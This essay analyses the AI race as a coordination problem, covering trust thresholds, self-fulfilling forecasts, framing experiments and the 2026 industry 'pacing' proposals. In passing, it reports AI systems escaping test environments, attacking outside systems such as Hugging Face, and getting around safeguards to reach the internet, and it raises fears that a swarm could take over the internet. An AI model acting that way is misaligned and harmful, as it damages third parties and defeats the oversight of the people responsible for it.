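The trouble with the inspectorate for twenty governments is that it works almost as well without any one of them. The most dangerous AI development involves far fewer parties, and an agreement between the United States and China needs both countries. Suppose an inspectorate costs each of them 1.5 and is worth 2 to each if both contribute, but nothing otherwise. If China contributes, the United States gains 0.5 by contributing and nothing by refusing. Each side does best to contribute if the other will, so the second-order game is a stag hunt, even if the race itself is a prisoner's dilemma. If each side gets its money back when the other refuses, it loses nothing by offering.

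Having only two parties helps here only because both are indispensable. If each contribution were worth 1 to both governments whatever the other did, a government that contributed would still give up 1.5 to gain 1, and two parties would fail just as twenty did. An inspectorate is closer to the case where both are indispensable, since neither power can inspect the other's data centres without its consent. But the calculation covers only whether the governments create the inspectorate, and each must still prefer obeying it to cheating.

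Governments can also proceed in small steps, as Ostrom found many communities had done. Suppose a government fears losing 5 units of value if its rival breaks a promise. If the two divide the exchange into ten steps, each worth 0.5, and stop at the first violation, neither can lose more than about 0.5 to the other's cheating. They might start by reporting large training runs and later admit inspectors. Each step also gives both sides evidence about how the other behaves. This approach fails if one step is worth far more than the rest, such as a last step that means giving up a decisive lead. It also takes time, which a fast race may not allow.

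Someone outside the race can also do the enforcing. Companies have a government above them that can do this, but countries don't. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people in AI safety have given up on policy because AI may soon be able to train its own more powerful successors. They call giving up "not just defeatist, but premature". They agree that federal legislation looks unlikely within a few months, but see more hope in the American states. On 18 November 2026, California published a report, commissioned by its governor, that proposed giving the state power to cap such self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect said he would start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

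California has reasons to hesitate, since companies could move away and the state would lose tax revenue. But it can pass a law without China's agreement, and several leading developers are based there. Whether it will act is an open political question that a general argument about competition can't settle. Such a law wouldn't bind developers in China, so it would address only part of the race.

AI itself might make coordination easier. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the biggest reason for hope was that people would have AI advisers able to foresee trouble and help them respond. But he said this might not be enough, because everyone may see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate, as before the First World War, and governments may not let citizens have AI that would help them resist. He said it wasn't at all clear which forces would prevail, which is a much weaker claim than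 that competition always wins.

Time affects all of these replies. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of adopting the levers each year while they still can. If they have two years, the chance that they act is 19%, and with case A's failure rates the overall probability of failure is about 77%. If they have five years, those figures are 41% and about 61%. Anything that keeps the levers usable for longer therefore also reduces the probability of failure. Christiano's call for better security is partly a proposal of this kind, and so are the measures in *Gradual Disempowerment* to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose control of them.

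### When a diagnosis becomes a forecast

The diagnostic defence still holds when failure is likely, provided that the levers would make failure substantially less likely and somebody can make their use more likely. Either condition can be true whether the overall probability of failure is 10% or 95%.

An author who expects failure should therefore explain why people won't use the means they have to prevent it. Some explanations leave room for change. If governments don't act because they don't believe in the danger, evidence and argument may persuade them. If they don't act because they can't verify a rival's promises, better inspections would help. Yudkowsky's pessimism is mostly of the first sort, since he thinks a saner world would stop and ours isn't sane enough. This gives him a reason to keep talking to people.

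Other explanations of a trap rule out every way of escaping it. If every company that shows restraint loses its market, every government that restrains companies loses to its rivals, and every electorate that demands restraint finds its government powerless, then no one can use the diagnosis. The author may still describe a treaty that would work if it existed, but the same theory implies that it never will, so describing it gives no one a way out.

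Christiano's argument is a diagnosis by this test, because he tells today's companies what to do and explains how doing so would make later restraint possible. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a diagnosis of the present, when governments still depend on their citizens. Duvenaud's account of later politicians who make promises they can't keep is a forecast. It could still be useful as a warning about how long people's means of influence will last, but only to those who act before it comes true.

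## Can predicting failure make it more likely?

Someone who predicts failure may help to cause it, because people act on what they expect others to do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) illustrated this with an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others into joining it, and within two days the rumour is true. Another of his examples is two countries that believe war is inevitable and arm in response to each other until war comes. Merton noted that the prophet can then cite what happened as proof of having been right all along.

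Merton also mentioned the opposite case, in which a forecast leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. He called this a suicidal prophecy, though the more common term is a self-defeating forecast.

Merton required a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false at first. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that there may be no prior fact that would make it false. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different result. He also requires that some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening, as the depositors do. That would exclude many cases in the AI race, since an executive who races because rivals are racing may understand that the race sustains itself. The fatalism objection requires only that people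 acting on the forecast make its outcome more likely.

Biggs's question is a useful check on claims about rhetoric. He doubts one of Merton's examples, in which white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be less intelligent. The belief may have been an excuse for hostility, in which case correcting it would not have improved black Americans' education. Similarly, a company may say that it has to race because China will, when it would race even if it were persuaded that China was ready to stop.

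An accurate forecast can still be self-fulfilling. Suppose a treaty has a 70% chance of passing if most legislators expect it to pass and a 10% chance if most expect it to fail. An analyst they all believe can announce either figure and be right. A self-defeating forecast may make an honest analyst look foolish. Suppose a catastrophe is 90% likely if nobody warns of it, and every ten points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to cut the risk by five points. If an analyst announces 90%, the risk falls to 45%. Only a forecast of 60% would match the risk after publication.

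### Which games respond to a forecast

A forecast of what the other side will do changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can determine the outcome of a stag hunt. If A believes a forecast that B will race, A should race. If B knows that A believes it, B should race too, even if B thinks the forecast is nonsense.

In a game of chicken, the same forecast has the opposite effect.

| Game | Best reply to a rival who is expected to race | Effect of announcing that both will race |
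|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race, as always | None |
| Stag hunt | Race | Self-fulfilling |
| Chicken | Pause | Self-defeating |

The first row applies to a single round. When the game repeats, the threat of future racing may be the only thing sustaining a pause, and a company that expects its rival to break the pause next month does better by breaking it at the same time. Forecasts can also affect whether anyone builds levers such as an inspectorate. Setting up an inspectorate that needs both the United States and China is a stag hunt even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so a government that expects the other to refuse has little reason to prepare an offer.

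### How much trust a pause needs

In Papenhausen's model of the race, a side does better to pause once it thinks the chance *q* that its rival will also pause is high enough. The threshold depends on the value of victory *W*, the harm from catastrophe *D* and the risk *p* of catastrophe if the AI is built.

If we weight the model's payoffs by *q*, pausing is worth

−(1 − *q*)[(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*].

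Building is worth

*q*(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

Most of the terms cancel when we compare the two, and pausing is at least as good when *qpD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*q* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*).

(The payoffs come from Papenhausen's essay; the threshold is a calculation added here.) The result holds because a side that pauses gives up (1 − *p*)*W* whatever the rival does, but avoids the danger *pD* only if the rival pauses too. The (1 − *p*)*W* is the value of the forgone victory or even chance of avoiding defeat.

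In the earlier example, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the trust needed to cooperate fell from 44% to 11% as the risk from building the AI rose from 20% to 50%. Warning people about that risk therefore helps cooperation, but predicting that rivals will race makes people trust them less, which harms it.

Many pessimists argue both that AI is dangerous and that rivals won't pause. Suppose a government puts the risk at 20% and the chance that its rival will pause at 50%, which makes it just willing to pause. If an adviser persuades it that the rival's chance of pausing is only 30%, it decides to build. If the adviser also persuades it that the risk is 30%, it needs only a 26% chance that the rival will pause, so it is willing to pause again. A listener who hears only an overall p(doom) may take it as a reason to stop, because AI is dangerous, or as a reason to carry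 on, because nobody else will stop.

A warning can also do harm by making the prize look bigger. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of existential risk portrays AI as all-powerful and feeds the idea that America must keep it from China. In the model, that means a higher *W*. If a warning raises *p* from 20% to 30% but also doubles *W*, the trust each side needs rises from 44% to 52%. If it raises *p* to 50% instead, the trust needed falls to 22%, even with *W* doubled. So the warning needs to be mainly about losing control, because dwelling on the power that superintelligence would give its owner may encourage people to race.

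False optimism is still not a good policy. A government that paused because somebody had exaggerated its rival's goodwill would be worse off when the rival went ahead with development. Merton also doubted that education or propaganda could do much to change the beliefs behind a self-fulfilling prophecy. Deposit insurance helps prevent bank runs without requiring depositors to trust one another, since an insured depositor gets paid whether or not the others panic. Inspections and penalties could similarly help sustain a pause without requiring rival governments to trust one another.

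### The same game under two names

The model assumes that people's choices depend on what they expect of each other. Experimenters have tested this by changing only a game's name. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half of each group heard it called the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game, or Hebrew equivalents. Among the students, about two thirds of those playing the Community Game cooperated in the first round, compared with about one third of those playing the Wall Street Game.

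The experimenters also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate. The players' reputations did not indicate who would cooperate, and the predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name.

A game's name might matter because it makes people care more about cooperating, or because it changes what they expect the other player to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) separated these explanations in *Social framing effects*. As usual, people cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. But the difference disappeared when only one of the two controlled her own action, and when one player moved first and the other could see the move. If the name had made people care more about cooperating, the difference should have remained in both versions. The name seems to have mattered because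 each player used it to guess what the other would choose.

This is surprising in a prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player has no use for such a guess. The likely explanation is that only the monetary payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. Many people would rather cooperate with a cooperator than take advantage of one, and for them the game is a stag hunt.

Later results make the effect of the game's name look less reliable. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), which used a repeated game with a first and a second mover, people contributed more when the experimenters called it the Wall Street game. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing across a series of public goods games, but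 finds that both beliefs and preferences predict cooperation. The results are therefore more consistent on the importance of expectations than on which words produce trust.

These laboratory experiments are weak evidence about what happens when officials call AI development an "arms race". Two strangers in a laboratory know almost nothing about each other, so even the name of the game is a clue to how the other will play. American and Chinese officials have intelligence reports and decades of dealings to go on, so they should learn much less from the name.

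### An experimental race

A more recent experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), is closer to the subject. It paired people recruited online as rival companies, with 338 participants in the final analysis. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

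Playing safe earned 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Playing unsafe earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

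We can work out which game this is from the expected earnings of players who pick one course and stick to it for an average-length race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90% the choice between these two courses is a stag hunt, so what players expect of each other should matter. (Real players could also mix the two or copy each other, which complicates the picture.)

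The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Players played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

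These findings fit the idea that racing spreads through fear of being left behind, but they came from a search through the data after the planned tests had failed. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the link between one round's move and the next may not be causal, because both depend on everything that happened before. The players were also reacting to what a rival had done, which is much stronger evidence than a pundit's forecast of what a rival will do. And in the experiment a player who lost the race escaped the setback, whereas in Papenhausen's model both sides suffer the catastrophe.

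### Do warnings about danger make people act?

In the trust calculation, convincing people of the risk is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act. Recent evidence about AI bears on whether they do.

In March 2026, researchers surveyed people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The question was about AI developed "unimpeded", so the answers are close to estimates of the risk if AI is built. In Papenhausen's model, with catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, such a change would lower the trust needed from 11% to about 5%. But the respondents had chosen to attend, there was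 no comparison group, and the researchers didn't ask whether respondents expected anyone to act.

Many Americans already believe in the danger and do little about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, barely more than the 6% among all voters.

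This could be fatalism, or people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may not quite mean it, or may think it is a long way off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests several obstacles, including reluctance to think about death, difficulty imagining exponential growth and a lack of connection to people's own lives. In the study's test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

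Conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026 responded to a combination of the two. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present harms, then describing a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to catastrophe. Focus groups can show how people understand a message, but not how many voters it would persuade or whether the people who like it would call their representative.

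Most research on frightening messages comes from health campaigns. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

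That counts against the claim that alarm alone makes people give up. But the remedies in such campaigns are usually things one person can do, such as getting vaccinated. A treaty requires cooperation, and a citizen may accept that one would work while doubting that enough others will demand it.

Climate change resembles AI more closely in this respect. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, a message presenting the consequences of climate change in gloomy terms, raised people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also gave participants a dull number-checking task in which each completed page paid for a tree. None of the interventions got people to do more of this task, and several, including the gloomy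 message, got them to do less.

So a message can spread well and still discourage effort. The number of people who repeat a warning isn't a reliable measure of whether it motivates them to act. We can't tell from the experiment how such messages affect lawmakers, who might respond to the online attention even if the people sharing the messages don't plant trees.

### What people hear about the rival

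Trust also depends on forecasts of what rivals will do. Fewer experiments on AI have tested these forecasts, and none settles the question.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American public opinion, tested three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all. Only the Musk article had much effect. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI.

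This fits the idea that warnings help, but the similar warning quoting Hawking had little effect, so the result may be fragile. The experiment can't measure the effect of predicting a race, because all participants, including those who read no article, were first told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Even so, Americans on average weakly supported both military investment and cooperation with China, and many saw no conflict between them.

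*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small pilot that tested more directly whether talk of conflict makes it more likely. The participants were 42 people from a LessWrong discussion group. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They then gave higher estimates than the other group for four kinds of cooperation over the next hundred years. On average, they put the chance that the two countries would robustly pause AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. That would make the scenario slightly self-defeating, but 38% of those who read it also authorised the strike. A later test of a similar scenario on about forty Americans found no significant change in attitudes to cooperation.

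In a preregistered experiment with a large British sample, reported in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026) encouraged some participants to see social and economic life as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is another's loss. This reduced support for redistributing money internationally, although the material used to do this didn't mention redistribution. A similar effect on support for an AI treaty is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

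Talk of a race hasn't persuaded most American voters that they have to win whatever the consequences. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. If governments are putting the lead ahead of stricter rules, they aren't simply following public opinion.

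### When governments are the audience

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking about one, which exist even if nobody is racing yet. Such talk could make governments less willing to cooperate on safety and more willing to cut corners.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how this might work. When American companies warn that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, they are trying to win support in Washington, but leaders in Beijing can hear them too. If Chinese leaders believe the warning, they have reason to spend more on catching up, or even to disrupt the chip supply so that nobody gets there. American officials then see the Chinese effort as proof that the warning was right. In the trust calculation, this rhetoric makes coordination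 harder because it both raises the value of winning and lowers each side's expectation that the other will stop. Doubling *W* alone would raise the trust needed at a 20% risk from 44% to 89%.

Werner cites a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, announced in May 2024, as part of China's response. But by then the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and a government cut off from foreign chips would want to make its own regardless of what American executives were saying. To apply Biggs's test, we would need to know what China would have done under the same restrictions without the speeches, and nobody can run that experiment.

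The same difficulty affects stronger claims about the rhetoric. In 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported evidence that the American story misrepresents China's priorities and said the story appears to be undermining international cooperation. If China is less committed to racing than Washington believes, the forecast could be false in the way Merton described. But a false belief about China makes a difference only if Washington would have acted differently without it.

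Some of the forecasts may be true. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues against an AI agreement on the ground that Beijing "intends to cheat", and compares the situation to Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. If China would gain by cheating whatever America did, the game is not a stag hunt, and the forecast does no harm and is useful to anyone designing inspections. If China would cheat only because it expected America to do the same, the forecast adds to the distrust that causes the cheating. Evidence of past cheating doesn't tell us which is the case, because a government might have broken an agreement out of suspicion, as in a stag hunt, or for gain, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

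American policy combines the two messages from the trust calculation. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is sceptical of both, describes one story in which AI may escape human control and another in which America must beat China to it. The first is a reason for both countries to slow down, which conflicts with America speeding up alone to win, yet many of the most influential people in AI try to believe both stories. In Papenhausen's terms, they have a high *p* and a low *q*. They aren't necessarily confused, because at a risk of 20%, someone who thinks the rival has a 30% chance of pausing should build while wishing that neither side would. But each time they say publicly that the rival won't stop, they make a joint pause a little harder to achieve.

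### Giving up on legislation

A forecast of failure can also reach people campaigning for restraint. In November 2026, new evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI led some people to expect self-improving AI as early as the following summer. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that some people in the San Francisco Bay Area had "basically given up on legislation or bilateral treaties" because they thought neither could come in time. If they were right, the only option left would be to persuade AI companies to slow down on their own, which Piper called "a terrible plan". In the newsletter that quoted Piper, Shakeel Hashim also argued against giving up. He cited the hopes for California described earlier, two new federal bills, and growing calls in Congress for a ban on self-improving AI.

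The people they criticised may have been right about how little time was left. When time is short, it is sensible to switch to whatever can still work, and someone who does so hasn't stopped trying. But their forecast depended partly on what they themselves would do. Suppose a federal law has a 10% chance of passing if its supporters keep working on it and a 3% chance if they leave. If they predict 3% and then leave, their leaving makes the prediction accurate. They should instead compare the seven percentage points they could add by staying with what they might achieve by lobbying the companies.

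Neither Hashim nor Piper offered evidence that people leaving had reduced any bill's chances, and if only a few left, the effect may have been tiny. But a few experienced people can matter a great deal in a new area of law, because somebody has to draft the bills and explain them to legislators. The remaining plan also depends on the companies' trust in one another. If the race is a stag hunt, they might be able to slow down together without a law, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, reassuring them about their rivals' intentions will not be enough.

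The political odds may also change suddenly. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would rapidly change which policies politicians were willing to consider. If that happened, legislators would need a bill within weeks, and people who had stopped drafting one because they thought it couldn't pass would have nothing ready.

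## What happened when AI companies described their own race as a trap in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, leaders of the companies racing to build AI said publicly that they couldn't slow down alone and asked for help. This partly tests the diagnostic reading, because if naming a trap helps people build mechanisms for escaping it, some should have followed.

### A statement from inside the companies

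On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said people might need more time, but each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, not that anyone slow down yet.

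Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This can matter a great deal in a stag hunt. Suppose the leaders of companies A and B both privately want to slow down, and a friend at B has told A so. A still can't rely on B, because B will pause only if it expects A to pause, and B may not know what A has heard. A public list with names from both companies removes many of these doubts at once. People in Alexander's country of electric shocks would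 have had to remove them gradually, through private conversations such as those at family dinners.

But an employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, and readers also learned that the signatories expected nobody to go first. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must coordinate to survive. In a stag hunt, a comment like this helps if rivals take it to mean that no one will stop alone, but does harm if they conclude that no one will ever stop.

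The request also left open who should move first. The AI Futures Project, a research group, had earlier published a plan in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group replied that it might be better to start at home, since a government can at least fine its own companies.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic had already promised in June to bring governments, researchers and rivals together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On 12 September its chief executive published a plan, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.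 The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on safety. He proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order.

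*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who would monitor each company with the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else.

*Coordination among democracies* is a mutual commitment in which companies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some forms would be legally difficult and need government support.

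*Global coordination* would extend such commitments to China and other authoritarian states, with some way of checking compliance. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, sets out the levels of agreement Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival states to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

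One advantage of a speed limit over a pause is that a government gains less by cheating, so a smaller penalty might deter it. Suppose a government cheats for six months before anyone notices. It gains six months of full-speed progress on everyone else if they have stopped, but only three if they are moving at half speed.

The other companies answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman also promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators, and said it needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

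These endorsements were easy to make, but they gave anyone who had doubted that Musk would ever accept a slowdown a reason to think it more likely. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on players expecting each other to cooperate. None of the four said how much of a slowdown would be enough.

### What companies and governments did next

By early December, there was something to show for each step.

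| Step | Lever | What people had done | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Monitoring | Three outside organisations had staff inside Anthropic, and six companies had endorsed outside evaluation | A penalty for a company that ignores its evaluators |
| Coordination among democracies | Mutual commitment, with government penalties | A voluntary accord, proposals for laws, and delays by single companies | A shared limit on pace that anyone could enforce |
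| Global coordination | Commitment between states | The White House had taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China | Inspections, and any limit to inspect |

Monitoring had advanced furthest. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names the evaluators at Anthropic as SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

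On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies endorsed four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord therefore spread the idea of monitoring across the industry without the slowdown that monitoring was supposed to verify. Ostrom's laboratory groups often kept promises that nobody enforced, but they saw the group's total after every round, and the accord gives the companies no comparable information.

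The hotline is the least substantial of the three results. Amodei praised it in a footnote to his November essay. It could help two governments tell an accident from an attack in a crisis, but it wouldn't show how fast either was developing AI.

On 30 November, in that second essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and take in evaluators. It would also set two direct limits. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and they could not train or release models that pass certain ability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred the thresholds because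 they reward companies for making their systems safer.

Unlike a cap on computing power, thresholds would shift part of the competition to safety research, because a company that wanted to move faster would have to get better at safety. This works only if someone outside the company decides whether the improvement is real. Amodei suggested giving that job to a federal centre for AI standards.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It will wait 14 days before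 using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

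None of this was law. California's report of 18 November, which proposed letting the state cap self-improvement and order shutdowns, came closest to the penalties needed to solve a prisoner's dilemma, but legislators weren't due to start on it until January. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. The three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass were instead part of his case for restraining China through chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as the MATCH proposal in the annual defence bill, the AI Overwatch bill and the Chip Security bill.

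Those controls help one of his steps but may hurt another. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. A longer lead therefore gives American companies more time to spend on safety. But global coordination depends on trust, and China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back.

Trump promised on the day of the accord not to "stifle" AI, and in November he still opposed robust regulation. The midterm elections may matter more, because the new Congress will have a Democratic majority. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for the new Congress.

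### Did Anthropic slow down?

On 5 November METR published the best evidence so far on the pace of work inside a leading company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that this estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

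The company calling most strongly for a slower pace had therefore been speeding up. METR finished its work in October, before the training delay and the waiting period, so its findings give a baseline speed against which to compare those measures. They aren't evidence that pacing failed.

If the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks in a year, and the company worked at twice its old pace for the other 46, it would still achieve about 1.8 times as much as in a year at the old pace. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, it would achieve about 1.2 times as much. The delay would cancel the acceleration only at the very bottom of METR's range. Even this calculation overstates the delay's effect, because a company can keep improving the models it already has.

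The waiting period is weaker than it sounds for a similar reason, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. A company that waits 14 days loses only the extra 20%, and can make up the lost work in a little over two days with the new model. After a 90-day wait, it would need 15 days. The rule would slow a company much more if each new model made research several times faster, which is when a limit would matter most.

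Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial". According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he pointed out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. So a delay can be small compared with the danger and still put a company that acts alone at a significant disadvantage, as it would in a trap.

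Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced. The company had listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The New Republic had argued that valuations would collapse if a company stopped. If shareholders will accept a short delay, the penalty for modest restraint is smaller than many people assumed. But the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before, and one day's trading can't show how investors would react to a year-long delay. AI stocks had also fallen in September after the chief executives called for a slowdown.

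### Sacks and Karpf

On the night the first essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged the two companies to start slowing down on their own. He wrote that refusing would suggest they only wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control.

Refusing the dare is only weak evidence that a company is insincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still race if nobody makes its rivals stop, and so will a company that wants to hold its rivals back. Suppose we think the two kinds are equally likely, and that a sincere company would refuse the dare 80% of the time and an insincere one 95% of the time. A refusal should then lower our estimate that the company is sincere only from 50% to 46%, while an acceptance should raise it to 80%.

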